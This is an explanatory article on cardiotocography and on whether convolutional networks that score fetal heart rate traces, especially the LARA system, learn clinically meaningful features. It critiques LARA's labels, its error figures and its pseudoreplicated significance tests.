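# Does a neural network that reads fetal heart rate traces learn clinically meaningful features? Output analysis, attention maps and deep-feature probes

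## Fetal heart rate traces, convolutional networks and what the claim means

Cardiotocography (CTG) is the continuous recording of a fetus's heart rate together with the mother's uterine contractions. Midwives and obstetricians use it, mostly during labour, to find fetuses that are running short of oxygen. Hospitals began using it in the late 1960s. Nearly 90% of women in labour in the United States now have continuous monitoring, according to *Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* (2025), a guideline from the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG). The traces are hard to read by eye, so researchers have long tried to automate the reading, in recent years with convolutional neural networks. These programs learn from labelled examples which shapes in a signal go with which answer.

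A neural network that reads fetal heart rate traces outputs a grade or a risk score without an explanation. Developers often say their network has learned the patterns obstetricians look for, as did the developers of LARA, a 2024 system from Peking University. Whether that is true depends largely on what the claim means, which in turn depends on what clinicians see in a trace, where the training labels come from and what the network computes.

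### Recording and reading a trace

Most recordings are made externally. A Doppler ultrasound sensor on the mother's abdomen detects the movement of the fetal heart, and the monitor estimates the rate from the repetition in the echo. A second sensor measures the tension of the abdominal wall, which shows how often contractions come but does not measure their strength reliably. Once the membranes have ruptured, clinicians can attach an electrode to the fetal scalp and time each heartbeat directly. The external signal is less dependable because it drops out, and the monitor sometimes counts each beat twice, counts only every second beat, or picks up the mother's heart by mistake. In digital form, the fetal heart rate (FHR) trace is a sequence of values in beats per minute, usually four per second.

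The international rules for reading a cardiotocogram (CTG) come from the International Federation of Gynecology and Obstetrics (FIGO). *FIGO consensus guidelines on intrapartum fetal monitoring* (Ayres-de-Campos, Spong and Chandraharan, 2015) covers interpretation, and the complete set of chapters (FIGO, 2024) adds the physiology. The American definitions differ slightly.

Clinicians first identify the baseline, which ACOG defines as the mean heart rate over ten minutes, excluding temporary rises and falls. ACOG puts the normal range at 110 to 160 beats per minute. A higher baseline (tachycardia) most often reflects fever in the mother. A lower one (bradycardia) can accompany drugs or an abnormal fetal heart rhythm, though values between 100 and 110 also occur in healthy fetuses.

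Variability is the size of the irregular fluctuations around the baseline, measured from peak to trough. The two branches of the autonomic nervous system produce it by speeding and slowing the heart, so its loss can mean that the brain is short of oxygen. Normal variability is about 5 to 25 beats per minute. FIGO counts variability as reduced only when it stays below 5 for more than 50 minutes, presumably because a healthy fetus in deep sleep can show borderline values for about that long. Computers often report a related figure, short-term variability (STV), in milliseconds.

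An acceleration is a rise of at least 15 beats per minute that lasts at least 15 seconds. Most accelerations accompany fetal movements, and clinicians take them as a good sign, except when they coincide with contractions, which suggests that the monitor is recording the mother's heart rate instead. A deceleration is a dip of the same minimum size, and clinicians classify decelerations by shape and timing.

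| Deceleration | Shape and timing | Usual explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Shallow and gradual, lowest at the peak of the contraction | Pressure on the fetal head; harmless |
| Variable | Abrupt, reaching its lowest level in under 30 seconds; timing varies | Pressure on the umbilical cord, which sets off a blood-pressure reflex |
| Late | Gradual, lowest after the peak of the contraction | Low oxygen in the fetal blood, which sets off a chemical reflex |
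| Prolonged | Lasts more than 2 or 3 minutes, depending on the guideline | Probably low oxygen, at least in part |

Early and late decelerations differ mainly in their timing relative to the contraction. A network that receives only the heart rate has no direct access to that timing and has to rely on the shape of the deceleration.

Accelerations and decelerations are events with a beginning and an end, so one can draw a box around them on the trace. A baseline of 170 beats per minute and a variability of 3 are states, spread evenly across the trace, and a short quiet stretch means nothing by itself. The absence of accelerations is also a state, and an awkward one because there is nothing on the trace to point to. This distinction matters for any method that colours the "important" parts of a trace, because a state, unlike a deceleration, has no obvious place to colour.

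### Expert grades, cord blood and later outcomes

The most direct way to label recordings for training a network is to have clinicians grade them. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Automated interpretation of cardiotocography using deep learning in a nationwide multicenter study*, collected CTGs from 22,522 deliveries at 14 South Korean hospitals and cut them into five-minute segments. Two obstetricians graded each segment, and a senior colleague settled disagreements. They graded a segment as abnormal if it showed late or variable decelerations, absent variability, or a sinusoidal pattern (a smooth regular wave that can indicate severe fetal anaemia). On recordings held back from training, the network reached an AUC between 0.86 and 0.90 (the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one). Because the labels were based on clinical patterns,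 the network could hardly score that well without responding to those patterns or to something closely tied to them. However, a five-minute segment is too short to show whether reduced variability has lasted 50 minutes.

The most common alternative is the acidity of umbilical cord blood just after birth. A fetus without enough oxygen produces lactic acid, which lowers the blood's pH, a condition called acidemia. Cut-offs vary. FIGO defines metabolic acidosis as a pH below 7.00 together with a marked loss of the blood's buffering capacity, while research datasets use cut-offs up to 7.20. *Predicting Intrapartum Acidemia* (Varisco, Steyde and colleagues, 2026) reports that 7 to 9% of newborns fall below 7.20, 1 to 3% below 7.10, and at most 1.3% below 7.00. The higher cut-offs supply more cases for training, but most of those babies are well.

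In *Deep neural network-based classification of cardiotocograms outperformed conventional algorithms*, Ogasawara, Ikenoue and colleagues (2021) trained a small network called CTG-net on 162 abnormal and 162 normal deliveries and reached an AUC of 0.73. They counted a delivery as abnormal if the pH was below 7.20 or the one-minute Apgar score, a quick rating of the newborn's breathing, circulation and responsiveness, was below 7. The abnormal group's mean pH was 7.25, so many of these deliveries must have qualified on the Apgar score alone. Infection, birth trauma and drugs given to the mother can also lower that score, so a network trained on this label may learn signs of any of them.

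Cord pH has two further weaknesses as a training label. First, it gives one value for a whole recording, which O'Sullivan, Considine and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges of Developing Robust AI for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring*, call a weak label. If the cord slips down and gets trapped, the trace may change only during that event, yet every earlier minute carries the same label. Second, clinicians intervene when a trace looks alarming. A fetus with a truly alarming trace may be delivered quickly and have a normal cord pH, as Fogelberg, Wagner Bjurström and colleagues (2026) point out in *An attempt to improve recognition of fetal acidemia by a remodeled intrapartum cardiotocography classification*, and the dataset then records the alarm as false.

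Researchers would ideally predict lasting harm, above all brain injury from lack of oxygen. This affects 1 to 3 newborns in 1,000 in rich countries, and O'Sullivan and colleagues estimate that even at the higher rate, it would take over 30,000 deliveries to collect 100 cases. Most researchers instead use pH or expert grades, which are not interchangeable. In a public database of 552 recordings from a Czech hospital, 44 babies had a pH below 7.05, while three experts graded 115 of the traces pathological and another 275 suspect.

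### How well clinicians agree, and how well they predict

Readers of the same trace often disagree. Neri, Ramirez Zegarra and colleagues (2025), in *Interobserver agreement among midwives in cardiotocography interpretation using the 2015 FIGO guidelines*, gave 100 traces to six midwives who had the guideline in front of them. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when readers agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.35 for the overall grade (normal, suspicious or pathological), 0.43 for the baseline, 0.48 for decelerations (four of the midwives only) and 0.20 for variability. The three senior midwives agreed less with each other than the three juniors did.

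Other studies report different levels of agreement but rank the features similarly. One study in the review *Factors contributing to visual intrapartum cardiotocograph interpretation variation among healthcare professionals* found a kappa of 0.75 for the baseline and 0.01 for variability. Rovas, Minkauskiene and colleagues (2025), in *Interobserver agreement*, found that six clinicians agreed better on single features than on the overall assessment. Variability, which is physiologically important, seems to be the feature clinicians judge least reliably by eye. This makes a computed measure of variability attractive and an expert's grade of it a poor training label.

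Even if clinicians agreed with one another, their readings could be wrong. Ben M'Barek, Ben M'Barek and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale analysis of interobserver agreement and reliability in cardiotocography interpretation during labor*, asked 120 clinicians to predict from the last 45 minutes of a trace whether the pH would be below 7.15. It was below 7.15 in half of the 100 cases, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The clinicians were right 58% of the time. Yet the majority answers of residents, midwives and obstetricians matched in 82% of cases, with a kappa of 0.63. Taking the majority answer reduces individual variation, so this kappa can't be compared directly with the midwives' 0.35, but the results suggest that the professions share a way of reading traces that is often wrong about pH. The clinicians did much better when the pH was below 6.98, with 80% of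 their answers right.

Fogelberg and colleagues applied written guidelines to the last hour of CTG from 364 newborns with acidemia (mostly a pH below 7.05) and 728 healthy ones. The "pathological" grade of the FIGO guideline flagged 50.8% of the acidemic group (its sensitivity) and left 92.6% of the healthy group unflagged (its specificity). The British guideline, from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), had a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 70.6%. Both guidelines would look less useful in practice, because acidemia is rare outside a study that selects for it. Suppose it affects 1% of 10,000 births. The FIGO grade would then flag 51 of the 100 affected babies and about 730 of the others, so roughly one flag in 15 would be right, compared with one in 34 for NICE.

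A trace can also look normal when the baby has a low pH. Varisco and colleagues describe a series of 4,274 births in which 13 of the 42 babies with a pH of 7.1 or less had a trace in the normal category during the last half hour. FIGO, by contrast, holds that nobody has documented a lack of oxygen shortly after a normal tracing. Varisco and colleagues also report that up to 85% of traces in daily practice can fall into the American guideline's middle category, which is officially indeterminate.

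Individual patterns differ greatly in how strongly they are associated with acidemia. The odds ratios here, also from Fogelberg and colleagues, compare the odds of acidemia with and without each pattern; a ratio of 1 means no association.

| Pattern in the last hour | Newborns with acidemia | Healthy newborns | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate below baseline at least half the time for 30 minutes | 62.4% | 10.7% | 14 |
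| Five or more late decelerations | 35.4% | 5.8% | 9.0 |
| Variability under 2 beats per minute for 5 minutes | 13.7% | 0.5% | 30 |
| Baseline above 170 | 9.3% | 1.5% | 8.8 |
| Variability under 5 for 50 minutes, no accelerations | 4.1% | 1.4% | 3.6 |
| Repeated variable decelerations over 60 seconds long, for more than 30 minutes | 6.3% | 3.8% | 1.7 |

None of the guidelines compared includes the pattern in the top row, yet by itself it identified more of the acidemic newborns than all of FIGO's pathological criteria together. Reduced variability for 50 minutes is a textbook sign, but it added nothing once the other patterns were in the statistical model. So whether a feature is clinically recognised is a separate question from how well it predicts acidemia. The data come from one Swedish region and the last hour of labour, and the ranking may look different elsewhere, but that distinction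 would still hold.

### From a row of numbers to a risk score

A one-dimensional convolutional network (1D CNN) slides short rows of weights, called filters, along the trace. Take eight successive samples with a dip in them, far quicker than any real one so that the sums stay short:

140, 140, 140, 125, 110, 110, 125, 140

In this example, the filter's weights are 1, 0 and −1. At each position the network multiplies three neighbouring samples by these weights and adds up the products. The first position gives 140 − 140 = 0, the second gives 140 − 125 = 15, and the full output is 0, 15, 30, 15, −15, −30. The network then replaces negative values with zero, which leaves 0, 15, 30, 15, 0, 0. This filter therefore responds to falls in heart rate. A filter with the mirrored weights −1, 0 and 1 gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 15, 30 and responds to rises. In a real network the weights start out random, and training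 adjusts them in small steps to bring the final scores closer to the labels.

Each of these outputs depends on three samples, its receptive field, which at four samples a second cover less than a second of the trace. Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones, so their receptive fields are larger. An output from a second layer of width three depends on five of the original samples, or seven if the network keeps only every second output of the first layer. Each layer enlarges the receptive field by its filter width minus one, multiplied by the spacing of its inputs in original samples. CTG-net has three convolutional layers, and its first filters span 30 seconds, which Ogasawara and colleagues assume is long enough to capture a deceleration. However, a late deceleration takes at least 30 seconds just to reach its lowest point, so a later layer has to combine the descent with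 the recovery.

After the last layer, many networks apply global average pooling, which averages each filter's outputs over time to give one number per filter. The falls average 60/6 = 10 and the rises 45/6 = 7.5. These averages are the deep features. This example has two, but real networks often have hundreds. The network takes a weighted sum of them and adds a constant to get a raw score, the logit. With weights of 0.2 and 0.1 and a constant of −2, the logit is 2 + 0.75 − 2 = 0.75, and the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−0.75) converts it to a risk score of 0.68.

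The toy network cannot distinguish a baseline of 140 from one of 100, because the weights of each filter add up to zero, so subtracting 40 from every sample changes nothing. A filter with three equal weights could distinguish them. Pooling discards the position and order of events, so in recordings of equal length, one dip of 30 beats and two separate dips of 15 give the same average fall. Averaging also lets a network detect a state that lasts 50 minutes with filters that cover only seconds. If the software stores a gap in the recording as zeros, the fall filter outputs 140 at the edge of the gap, far more than for any deceleration, which is one way signal loss can affect a risk score.

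### Three claims in one sentence

Ogasawara and colleagues write that the layered processing in CTG-net is "similar to the obstetrician's reading procedure". They base this on the network's design, specifically the length of the filters and the order of the layers, but their tests measured accuracy. A network designed so that it could detect decelerations may still have learned to use other features in training. The claim that it has learned clinically meaningful features therefore needs separate evidence, and it combines three claims that each need a different kind.

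The weakest claim is that the deep features encode the clinical quantity, meaning that one can recover it from them. In the toy network, the two features add up to 17.5, which is exactly the average size of the change between samples two steps apart. Their sum is therefore a crude measure of variability, even though the filters themselves represent falls and rises. To support a claim of encoding, researchers have to show that a simple model can recover the quantity from the deep features of recordings it has not seen. They also have to compare the result with that of an untrained network, since random filters also preserve much of the signal.

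A stronger claim is that the network uses the quantity. If training had ended with output weights of 0.2 and −0.2, the score would depend on falls minus rises, and the total swing could double without changing the score as long as both grew by the same amount. Variability would still be present in the deep features but would have no influence on the score. Evidence of use therefore has to come from changing the quantity, holding everything else as steady as possible, and checking whether the score changes. A correlation between score and quantity across patients is much less convincing because clinical signs often occur together. In the Swedish data, a baseline rise of 20 beats or more had an odds ratio of 4.8 for acidemia, which fell to 2.8 when Fogelberg and colleagues excluded traces with a baseline above 160. A network that responded only to tachycardia would also give high scores to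 many traces with rising baselines.

Most readers probably take the claim in its strongest sense, that the network uses the feature in the clinically right direction. With the original weights of 0.2 and 0.1, more swing raises the risk score. This is right for decelerations but wrong for variability, where a loss of swing is the usual warning sign. Evidence for the strongest claim therefore has to include the sign and shape of the network's response across the clinically relevant range. A baseline heart rate can be too low or too high, so a risk score that climbs steadily from 100 to 180 beats per minute is wrong over part of that range, however strongly the network responds to the baseline.

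It also requires a standard, fixed in advance, for what counts as "right". The NICE guideline lists reduced variability for 30 to 50 minutes as a warning sign, but in the Swedish data it had no detectable association with acidemia (odds ratio 1.1). A network that ignored it would therefore fail a test against the guideline but pass one against the blood results.

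## LARA, a network that scores long fetal recordings

LARA (Long-term Antepartum Risk Analysis) scores fetal heart rate recordings that women make before labour, each lasting most of a day. Lin, Liu and colleagues developed it (*Deep Learning with Information Fusion and Model Interpretation for Health Monitoring*, 2024) because conventional check-up recordings last less than 40 minutes and can easily miss a period of low oxygen. Longer recordings might catch one, but they take too long to read by eye, and there is no clinical standard for interpreting them.

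### The recordings and their grades

The data come from 86 singleton pregnancies at Peking University Third Hospital between 2014 and 2018. Some women wore the monitor more than once, so there are 114 recordings, which average about 17 hours. The group was not typical, since half of the women delivered by caesarean and the babies in the training set weighed only 2.6 kg on average.

The monitor, a Monica AN24, picks up the electrical signal of the fetal heart through electrodes on the mother's abdomen. Long-term monitors generally avoid ultrasound because nobody knows whether hours of exposure could heat the fetus. But the electrical signal often drops out. In *A systematic scoping review to identify the design and assess the performance*, Tamber, Hayes and colleagues (2020) pooled eight studies of the AN24 and found a valid heart rate for 68% of recording time on average, with large differences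 between studies. Lin and colleagues excluded recordings with at least half of the signal missing, which left 132 of the initial 170, and selected the final 114 from these.

Two obstetricians, each with more than 20 years of experience, graded the recordings in 20-minute segments. Each segment started with five points and lost points for the following findings.

| Finding in the segment | Points lost |
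|---|---|
| Baseline below 110 or above 160 beats per minute | 1 |
| Variability of 5 or less for 10 minutes | 1 |
| Variability of 5 or less for 20 minutes | 2 |
| Variability above 25 for 20 minutes | 1 |
| Fewer than two accelerations, or only small or short ones | 1 |
| Variable deceleration lasting 30 to 60 seconds | 1 each |
| Late deceleration, or any deceleration longer than 3 minutes | 2 each |

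A score of 4 or 5 counts as normal and a score of 3 or less as abnormal. A segment with one minor fault is therefore still normal, but a single late deceleration makes a segment abnormal.

Twenty minutes of low variability also make a segment abnormal. This rule is stricter than the Canadian table for the same kind of recording, in UBC CPD's *Fundamentals of Fetal Health Surveillance*, which classes low variability as normal for up to 40 minutes. Variability normally falls during quiet sleep, which can last 50 to 90 minutes according to *Comparison of diurnal variations, gestational age and gender related differences* (Kapaya, Jacques and Anumba, 2018). Some of LARA's "abnormal" segments may therefore come from fetuses that were only asleep, and a network that learned the grades perfectly would flag them too. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not take sleep into account.

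### The network and its training

LARA's core is a 1D CNN that takes ten minutes of heart rate, or 2,400 samples, as input. It has 13 residual blocks, each with three convolutional layers. A residual block adds its input to its output, so its layers only have to learn a correction to the input, which makes a deep network easier to train.

The blocks also contain squeeze-and-excitation layers. Each one averages every filter's response over time, uses all the averages to compute a multiplier for each filter, and multiplies that filter's responses by it. In the toy network, where the filter for falls averaged 10 and the filter for rises averaged 7.5, multipliers of 0.9 and 0.2 would change the averages to 9 and 1.5. These layers weight filters rather than moments in the trace. Researchers often call this an attention mechanism, but LARA's attention maps come from a separate calculation, Grad-CAM.

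After the last block, global average pooling produces 1,024 deep features, and a single output layer turns them into a risk score between 0 and 1. The structure is the same as in the toy network, but with 1,024 features instead of two. A clinical sign can affect the score only through these features.

Lin and colleagues trained the network on 91 recordings from 64 women and tested it on 23 recordings from the other 22 women. Only 208 of the 3,196 training segments were abnormal. To reduce this imbalance, they cut each normal segment into two separate ten-minute windows, but moved the window through each abnormal segment one minute at a time, producing 11 overlapping windows. This raised the abnormal share of the training data from 6.5% to 27.7%. The extra abnormal windows added little variety, since neighbouring windows share nine minutes of data.

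The AUC rose from 0.773 to 0.872 after the resampling, but the resampling may not explain the whole gain. The precision and accuracy reported for the earlier version are consistent with a test set with about 5.5% abnormal segments, whereas the final test set had 7.3%, so the two versions may have been tested on different segments.

### How often the network is wrong

Lin and colleagues give the final network's sensitivity as 0.806 in the abstract and 0.887 in the results table. The other reported figures show that 0.887 is right. The test set contained 62 abnormal and 782 normal segments, and the accuracy (0.816), specificity (0.811), precision (0.271, the share of flags that were correct) and F1 score (0.415, which combines precision and sensitivity) all fit only if the network flagged 55 abnormal and 148 normal segments.

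| | Flagged by the network | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal according to the experts | 55 | 7 | 62 |
| Normal according to the experts | 148 | 634 | 782 |

The sensitivity is therefore 55/62, or 0.887. With a sensitivity of 0.806, the network would have found 50 of the 62 abnormal segments, and its precision would have been 0.25.

Of the network's 155 errors, 148 are false alarms, or normal segments flagged as abnormal. The network also misclassifies a larger share of normal segments (19%) than of abnormal ones (11%). Nearly three in four of its flags are wrong, and it raises about six false alarms per recording. Lin and colleagues acknowledge the high number of false positives, but they incorrectly state in one passage that most errors are abnormal segments mistaken for normal ones.

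Accuracy is not very informative here, because a program that called every segment normal would be 92.7% accurate. The sensitivity is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval would run from about 78% to 94% if the 62 abnormal segments were independent, and it is probably wider because segments from the same fetus are not independent. Lin and colleagues also seem to have used the test data to choose the flagging threshold, which would make the results at that threshold look somewhat better than they would on new recordings.

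### Where the graders' information and the network's input differ

Three design choices affect what the network could have learned, and the first is how to handle missing data. Lin and colleagues fill gaps with zeros to preserve the original data, and remove only gaps longer than ten minutes. Most researchers instead interpolate, drawing a line or smooth curve between the valid values on either side. Campos, Gonçalves and colleagues (2024), in *Fetal Heart Rate Preprocessing Techniques*, found interpolation in 30 of the 54 articles they reviewed. *Enhancing cardiotocography classification via ensemble learning and threshold optimization* takes a more cautious approach, interpolating gaps shorter than 15 seconds and discarding longer ones.

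Interpolation also has a drawback, because a straight line has no variability and can hide a deceleration. Filling gaps with zeros avoids adding a plausible but false heart rate, but it puts a sudden drop to 0 and back in the network's input, deeper than any real deceleration. If a tenth of a window is missing, the average of the stored values drops from 140 to 126, and if a third is missing, it drops to 93. With this design, the network may have learned to ignore zeros or to treat them as a sign of risk.

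A second problem is that each grade describes 20 minutes, but the network receives only ten at a time. The window counts show that each window inherits its segment's grade, since 208 abnormal segments times 11 windows gives exactly the 2,288 abnormal windows that Lin and colleagues report. If a segment is abnormal only because of a deceleration between the second and the sixth minute, five of its 11 windows start after the deceleration has ended, so they show an unremarkable trace with an abnormal label.

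The mismatch also affects variability. Ten minutes of low variability lowers the score by one point, which leaves an otherwise perfect segment normal, while 20 minutes lowers it by two and makes the segment abnormal. Ten-minute windows from these two segments can look the same, and no network could reliably tell such windows apart. Some of LARA's errors may therefore reflect the labels more than a failure to detect low variability.

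The rubric deducts two points for a late deceleration, but LARA's network receives only the heart rate, so it has to judge these decelerations without the timing of the contractions. This was a choice, since the AN24 monitor can also record uterine activity, as Tamber and colleagues note. The missing timing probably matters less than it would during labour, when contractions are frequent.

### The Risk Index and its link to outcomes

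To score a whole recording, LARA slides its ten-minute window forward one minute at a time. Each minute, except those near the ends, falls within ten windows and so receives ten scores. LARA averages these to get a risk value for that minute, then averages the risk values across all minutes to get the Risk Index.

Lin and colleagues also tried two weighted versions of the first average. One gives higher scores more weight, so that low scores don't mask signs of danger. If five windows score 0.2 and five score 0.8, the result is 0.59 instead of 0.50. The other uses weights from Grad-CAM. The overall index did not differ significantly among the three versions.

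Because the Risk Index is an average over many hours, it responds more to lasting conditions than to brief events. For example, a 17-hour recording that scores 0.10 except for one hour at the maximum of 1 has a Risk Index of 0.15. A recording that scores 0.16 throughout has a higher index, even though its score never reaches an alarming level.

Lin and colleagues compared the index with the outcomes of the 86 pregnancies. They first defined a poor outcome as a baby below the 3rd percentile for weight, or pre-eclampsia (a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy) in a woman who already had high blood pressure. The index was higher in these pregnancies, and a difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0021). The result was not significant for brain disorders in the baby, such as bleeding or damage to the white matter (p = 0.12), but it was significant when they counted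 either kind of outcome (p = 0.029).

The paper's discussion presents the first result as a link with small babies, although the criterion also includes the mothers' pre-eclampsia. The comparison includes the 64 women whose recordings trained the network. Training used the experts' grades but not the women's outcomes, so the network's scores for these women probably follow the grades more closely than they would for new patients.

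The link with outcomes does not show which features of the trace produced it. Kapaya and colleagues used the same monitor on 31 small fetuses and 30 of normal size. In 90 minutes of good-quality recording at night, the small fetuses averaged 7.3 accelerations and the normal-sized ones averaged 13.2. A network that had learned to count accelerations could therefore give small fetuses a higher Risk Index for a clinically sound reason.

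However, the monitor captured a valid signal only 48.6% of the time in the small fetuses, compared with 75.7% in the others. Gaps were stored as zeros, so a network that responded only to missing data could produce the same link. Lin and colleagues excluded the worst recordings, but a recording with 45% of its signal missing would have stayed in. Medication could also contribute to the link, because the criterion includes pre-eclampsia and women with high blood pressure often take drugs for it. Kapaya and colleagues did not include women on beta-blockers, a common type of blood pressure drug, because these can affect the fetal heart rate.

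### The claim about what LARA learned

Lin and colleagues compared the network's scores with the experts' grades, coloured two traces with Grad-CAM, and used UMAP to plot the deep features in two dimensions. They conclude that all the results suggest the model "has learned the relevant and reasonable features" for analysing the heart rate. They did not edit traces to see whether the score changed, or try to predict the baseline or the variability from the deep features.

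Later researchers have cited LARA for its interpretability as well as its scores. In *FHRFormer*, Engan, Kanwal and colleagues (2026) describe LARA as a system that interprets the fetal heart rate through attention visualization and deep feature analysis.

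## Comparing the network's scores with expert grades and measured features

Lin and colleagues' output analysis compares the risk that LARA assigned to each test segment with the experts' grade. If the network has learned what obstetricians look for, it should assign higher risks to segments with worse grades. However, LARA was trained on the same kind of grades, so successful training would produce some agreement anyway. The comparison is evidence that LARA learned clinically meaningful features only where it adds information beyond the accuracy figures.

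### A score that squeezes the abnormal end

Lin and colleagues convert the network's risk to a score, −log₁₀(risk). A lower risk gives a higher score, so higher is better, as with the experts' grades, where 5 is the best. The table also gives the logit for comparison.

| Risk | Score | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.00 | −6.9 |
| 0.01 | 2.00 | −4.6 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | −2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 2.2 |
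| 0.99 | 0.004 | 4.6 |

Risks of 0.01 and 0.1 are one point apart on this scale, while risks of 0.9 and 0.99 are only 0.04 points apart. All risks above 0.5 fall within the top 0.30 points. The logit is symmetric around a risk of 0.5 and would have been a better choice for studying abnormal segments.

Lin and colleagues report that the mean score rises from grade 1 to grade 5, but a mean on this scale depends mostly on the safest segments. For example, four segments with risks of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001 have a mean score of 0.78, while four segments with a risk of 0.4 each have a mean score of 0.40. The first group looks safer, although its average risk is higher (0.68 versus 0.40). The reported rise could therefore come largely from a few very low risks in the better grades.

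The significance tests don't have this problem because they use only the order of the scores. Taking the negative logarithm reverses that order but doesn't otherwise change it.

### Why the two-class test repeats the AUC

Lin and colleagues report that normal segments have significantly higher scores than abnormal ones (p < 0.001). The standard test for this comparison is the Mann–Whitney test, also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test. It pairs every abnormal segment with every normal one and computes U, the number of pairs in which the normal segment has the higher score.

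Suppose three abnormal segments score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, and two normal ones score 0.4 and 1.2. Pairing each normal segment with each abnormal one gives six pairs. The normal segment with 0.4 scores higher than two of the abnormal segments, and the one with 1.2 scores higher than all three, so U is 5. The AUC is the share of correctly ordered pairs, which is 5/6, or 0.83. *Powerful Statistical Inference for Nested Data Using Sufficient Summary Statistics* (Dowding and Haufe, 2018) gives the general formula, in which the AUC equals U divided by the product of the two group sizes.

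LARA's 62 abnormal and 782 normal test segments make 48,484 pairs of one abnormal and one normal segment. The reported AUC of 0.872 means the network ranked about 42,280 of these pairs correctly. Random scores would rank half of them correctly on average, or 24,242, with a standard deviation of √(62 × 782 × 845 / 12) ≈ 1,848 if all segments were independent. LARA's result is 9.8 standard deviations above that average, far more than p < 0.001 requires, since any AUC above about 0.63 would have met that threshold.

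The two-class test is therefore another form of the accuracy result, so it isn't separate evidence about which features the network learned. It is also less informative than the AUC, which at least gives the size of the difference.

### What the five grades add

Lin and colleagues also found a significant difference across all five grades (p < 0.001). Much of that result again comes from comparing normal segments with abnormal ones, which the AUC already covers. The five-grade comparison adds information about the order within the normal grades (4 and 5) and within the abnormal grades (1, 2 and 3). LARA's training labels were only "normal" and "abnormal", so it wasn't trained to make these finer distinctions.

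According to Lin and colleagues, the network distinguishes well between grade 5, grade 4 and the abnormal segments as a group. It does worse within the abnormal grades, where the difference between grades 1 and 2 was not significant. They take the result for the normal grades as a sign that the network has learned the relevant features.

A grade 4 segment has lost one point for a minor fault, such as a fast baseline or too few accelerations. The network was trained to treat such segments as normal. If it still gives them higher risk scores than faultless segments, it probably learned to detect the fault from abnormal segments, where the same minor faults add up. It would then be responding to at least one of the signs on the experts' list, or to something that accompanies one.

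But the grade is a total, so it doesn't show which sign lowered it. A segment with a single late deceleration loses two points, as does one with a fast baseline and no accelerations, so both get a 3. If most grade 4 segments lost their point for missing accelerations, a network that responded only to accelerations would separate grades 4 and 5 well while ignoring the baseline, the variability and all decelerations. Even a perfect ordering across the five grades would show only that the network's score follows overall severity.

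A statistically significant difference between grades 4 and 5 can be very small. If the 782 normal segments were split evenly between these grades, the network would need to order only 54% of the pairs (one segment from each grade) correctly to reach p < 0.05, again assuming independent segments.

The abnormal grades have the opposite problem, with only 62 segments across three grades. With 20 segments each in grades 1 and 2, the network would have to order about 68% of the pairs correctly for the difference to be significant. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the network can't distinguish these grades, and Lin and colleagues reasonably suggest that more abnormal data might help. There may also be little difference to find, because the step from grade 2 to grade 1 can be one more short deceleration and the network processes only ten minutes at a time.

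### 844 segments from 23 recordings

All these p-values assume that the segments are independent, but the segments come from only 23 recordings of 22 pregnancies. Segments from the same fetus tend to resemble each other, so each one adds less information than a segment from a new fetus would.

*The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* gives an extreme example in which researchers measure two rats ten times each and test whether the average differs from 50. They get a p-value of 0.00000027 if they treat the 20 measurements as independent, but 0.29 if they use one average per rat.

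How much information remains depends on the intraclass correlation. It is 0 if two segments from the same recording are no more alike than two from different recordings, and 1 if all segments from a recording are identical. Parsons, Teare and Sitch (2018), in *Unit of analysis issues in laboratory-based research*, give the standard correction, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

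Here m is the number of segments per recording, which averages 844/23 = 36.7 for LARA. With an assumed correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 35.7 × 0.2 = 8.1, so the 844 segments carry as much information as about 100 independent ones (844/8.1). The equivalent number would be about 300 with a correlation of 0.05 and about 45 with a correlation of 0.5.

The value of 0.2 is a guess, since Lin and colleagues don't report the correlation of the scores. Measurements of heart rate suggest that 0.2 isn't too high. Zizzo, Kirkegaard and colleagues (2022, *Towards better reliability in fetal heart rate variability*) compared two stretches of one or two minutes from the same recording in up to 46 healthy fetuses. The correlation was 0.67 to 0.97 for the average interval between heartbeats and 0.18 to 0.89 for two common measures of variability, depending mainly on how they selected the stretches.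 But their fetuses ranged from 20 to 41 weeks of gestation, which makes differences between fetuses larger, and their recordings lasted only about 24 minutes. LARA's segments can be many hours apart, with periods of sleep and activity in between, so they are probably less alike.

The two-class result would remain significant after this correction. Dividing 9.8 standard deviations by the square root of 8.1 gives 3.4, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0006. If the correlation were 0.5, the p-value would be about 0.02. The finer comparisons are more likely to lose significance. A difference between grades 4 and 5 with an uncorrected p-value of 0.001 would have a corrected p-value above 0.2.

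This correction is rough. The formula fits best when each recording belongs entirely to one group. If most of LARA's recordings contained both normal and abnormal segments, differences between fetuses would partly cancel out and less information would be lost. But if the 62 abnormal segments came from four or five recordings, the results would depend heavily on those few fetuses.

Pooling segments can also create a correlation that doesn't exist within any recording. Dowding and Haufe simulated four subjects with 20 pairs of measurements each. The two measurements were almost uncorrelated within each subject (at most 0.14 in absolute value), but their correlation in the pooled data was 0.98 because subjects who were high on one measurement were also high on the other.

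The same could happen with LARA. Suppose the network responded only to the baseline, which changes little over a recording, and the fetuses with the fastest baselines also had the most abnormal segments. The pooled scores would then follow the grades quite well, even if they did not show which 20 minutes of a given recording were abnormal.

A simple safeguard is to calculate the AUC within each recording that has both kinds of segment and then combine the results. Dowding and Haufe describe a way to do this that gives more weight to the more precise values. Parsons and colleagues recommend either one summary value per subject or a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates variation between subjects separately from variation within them. A high average AUC within recordings would show that LARA's scores follow changes in the trace and not just differences between fetuses.

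### A network trained on outcomes

Comparing scores with measured features is more informative than comparing them with grades, because it can link a score to a particular sign. It is even more informative when the training labels don't come from clinical signs. In *Multimodal Deep Learning for Predicting Adverse Birth Outcomes*, Asfaw, Jordanov and colleagues (2023) made this comparison on a much larger scale than LARA.

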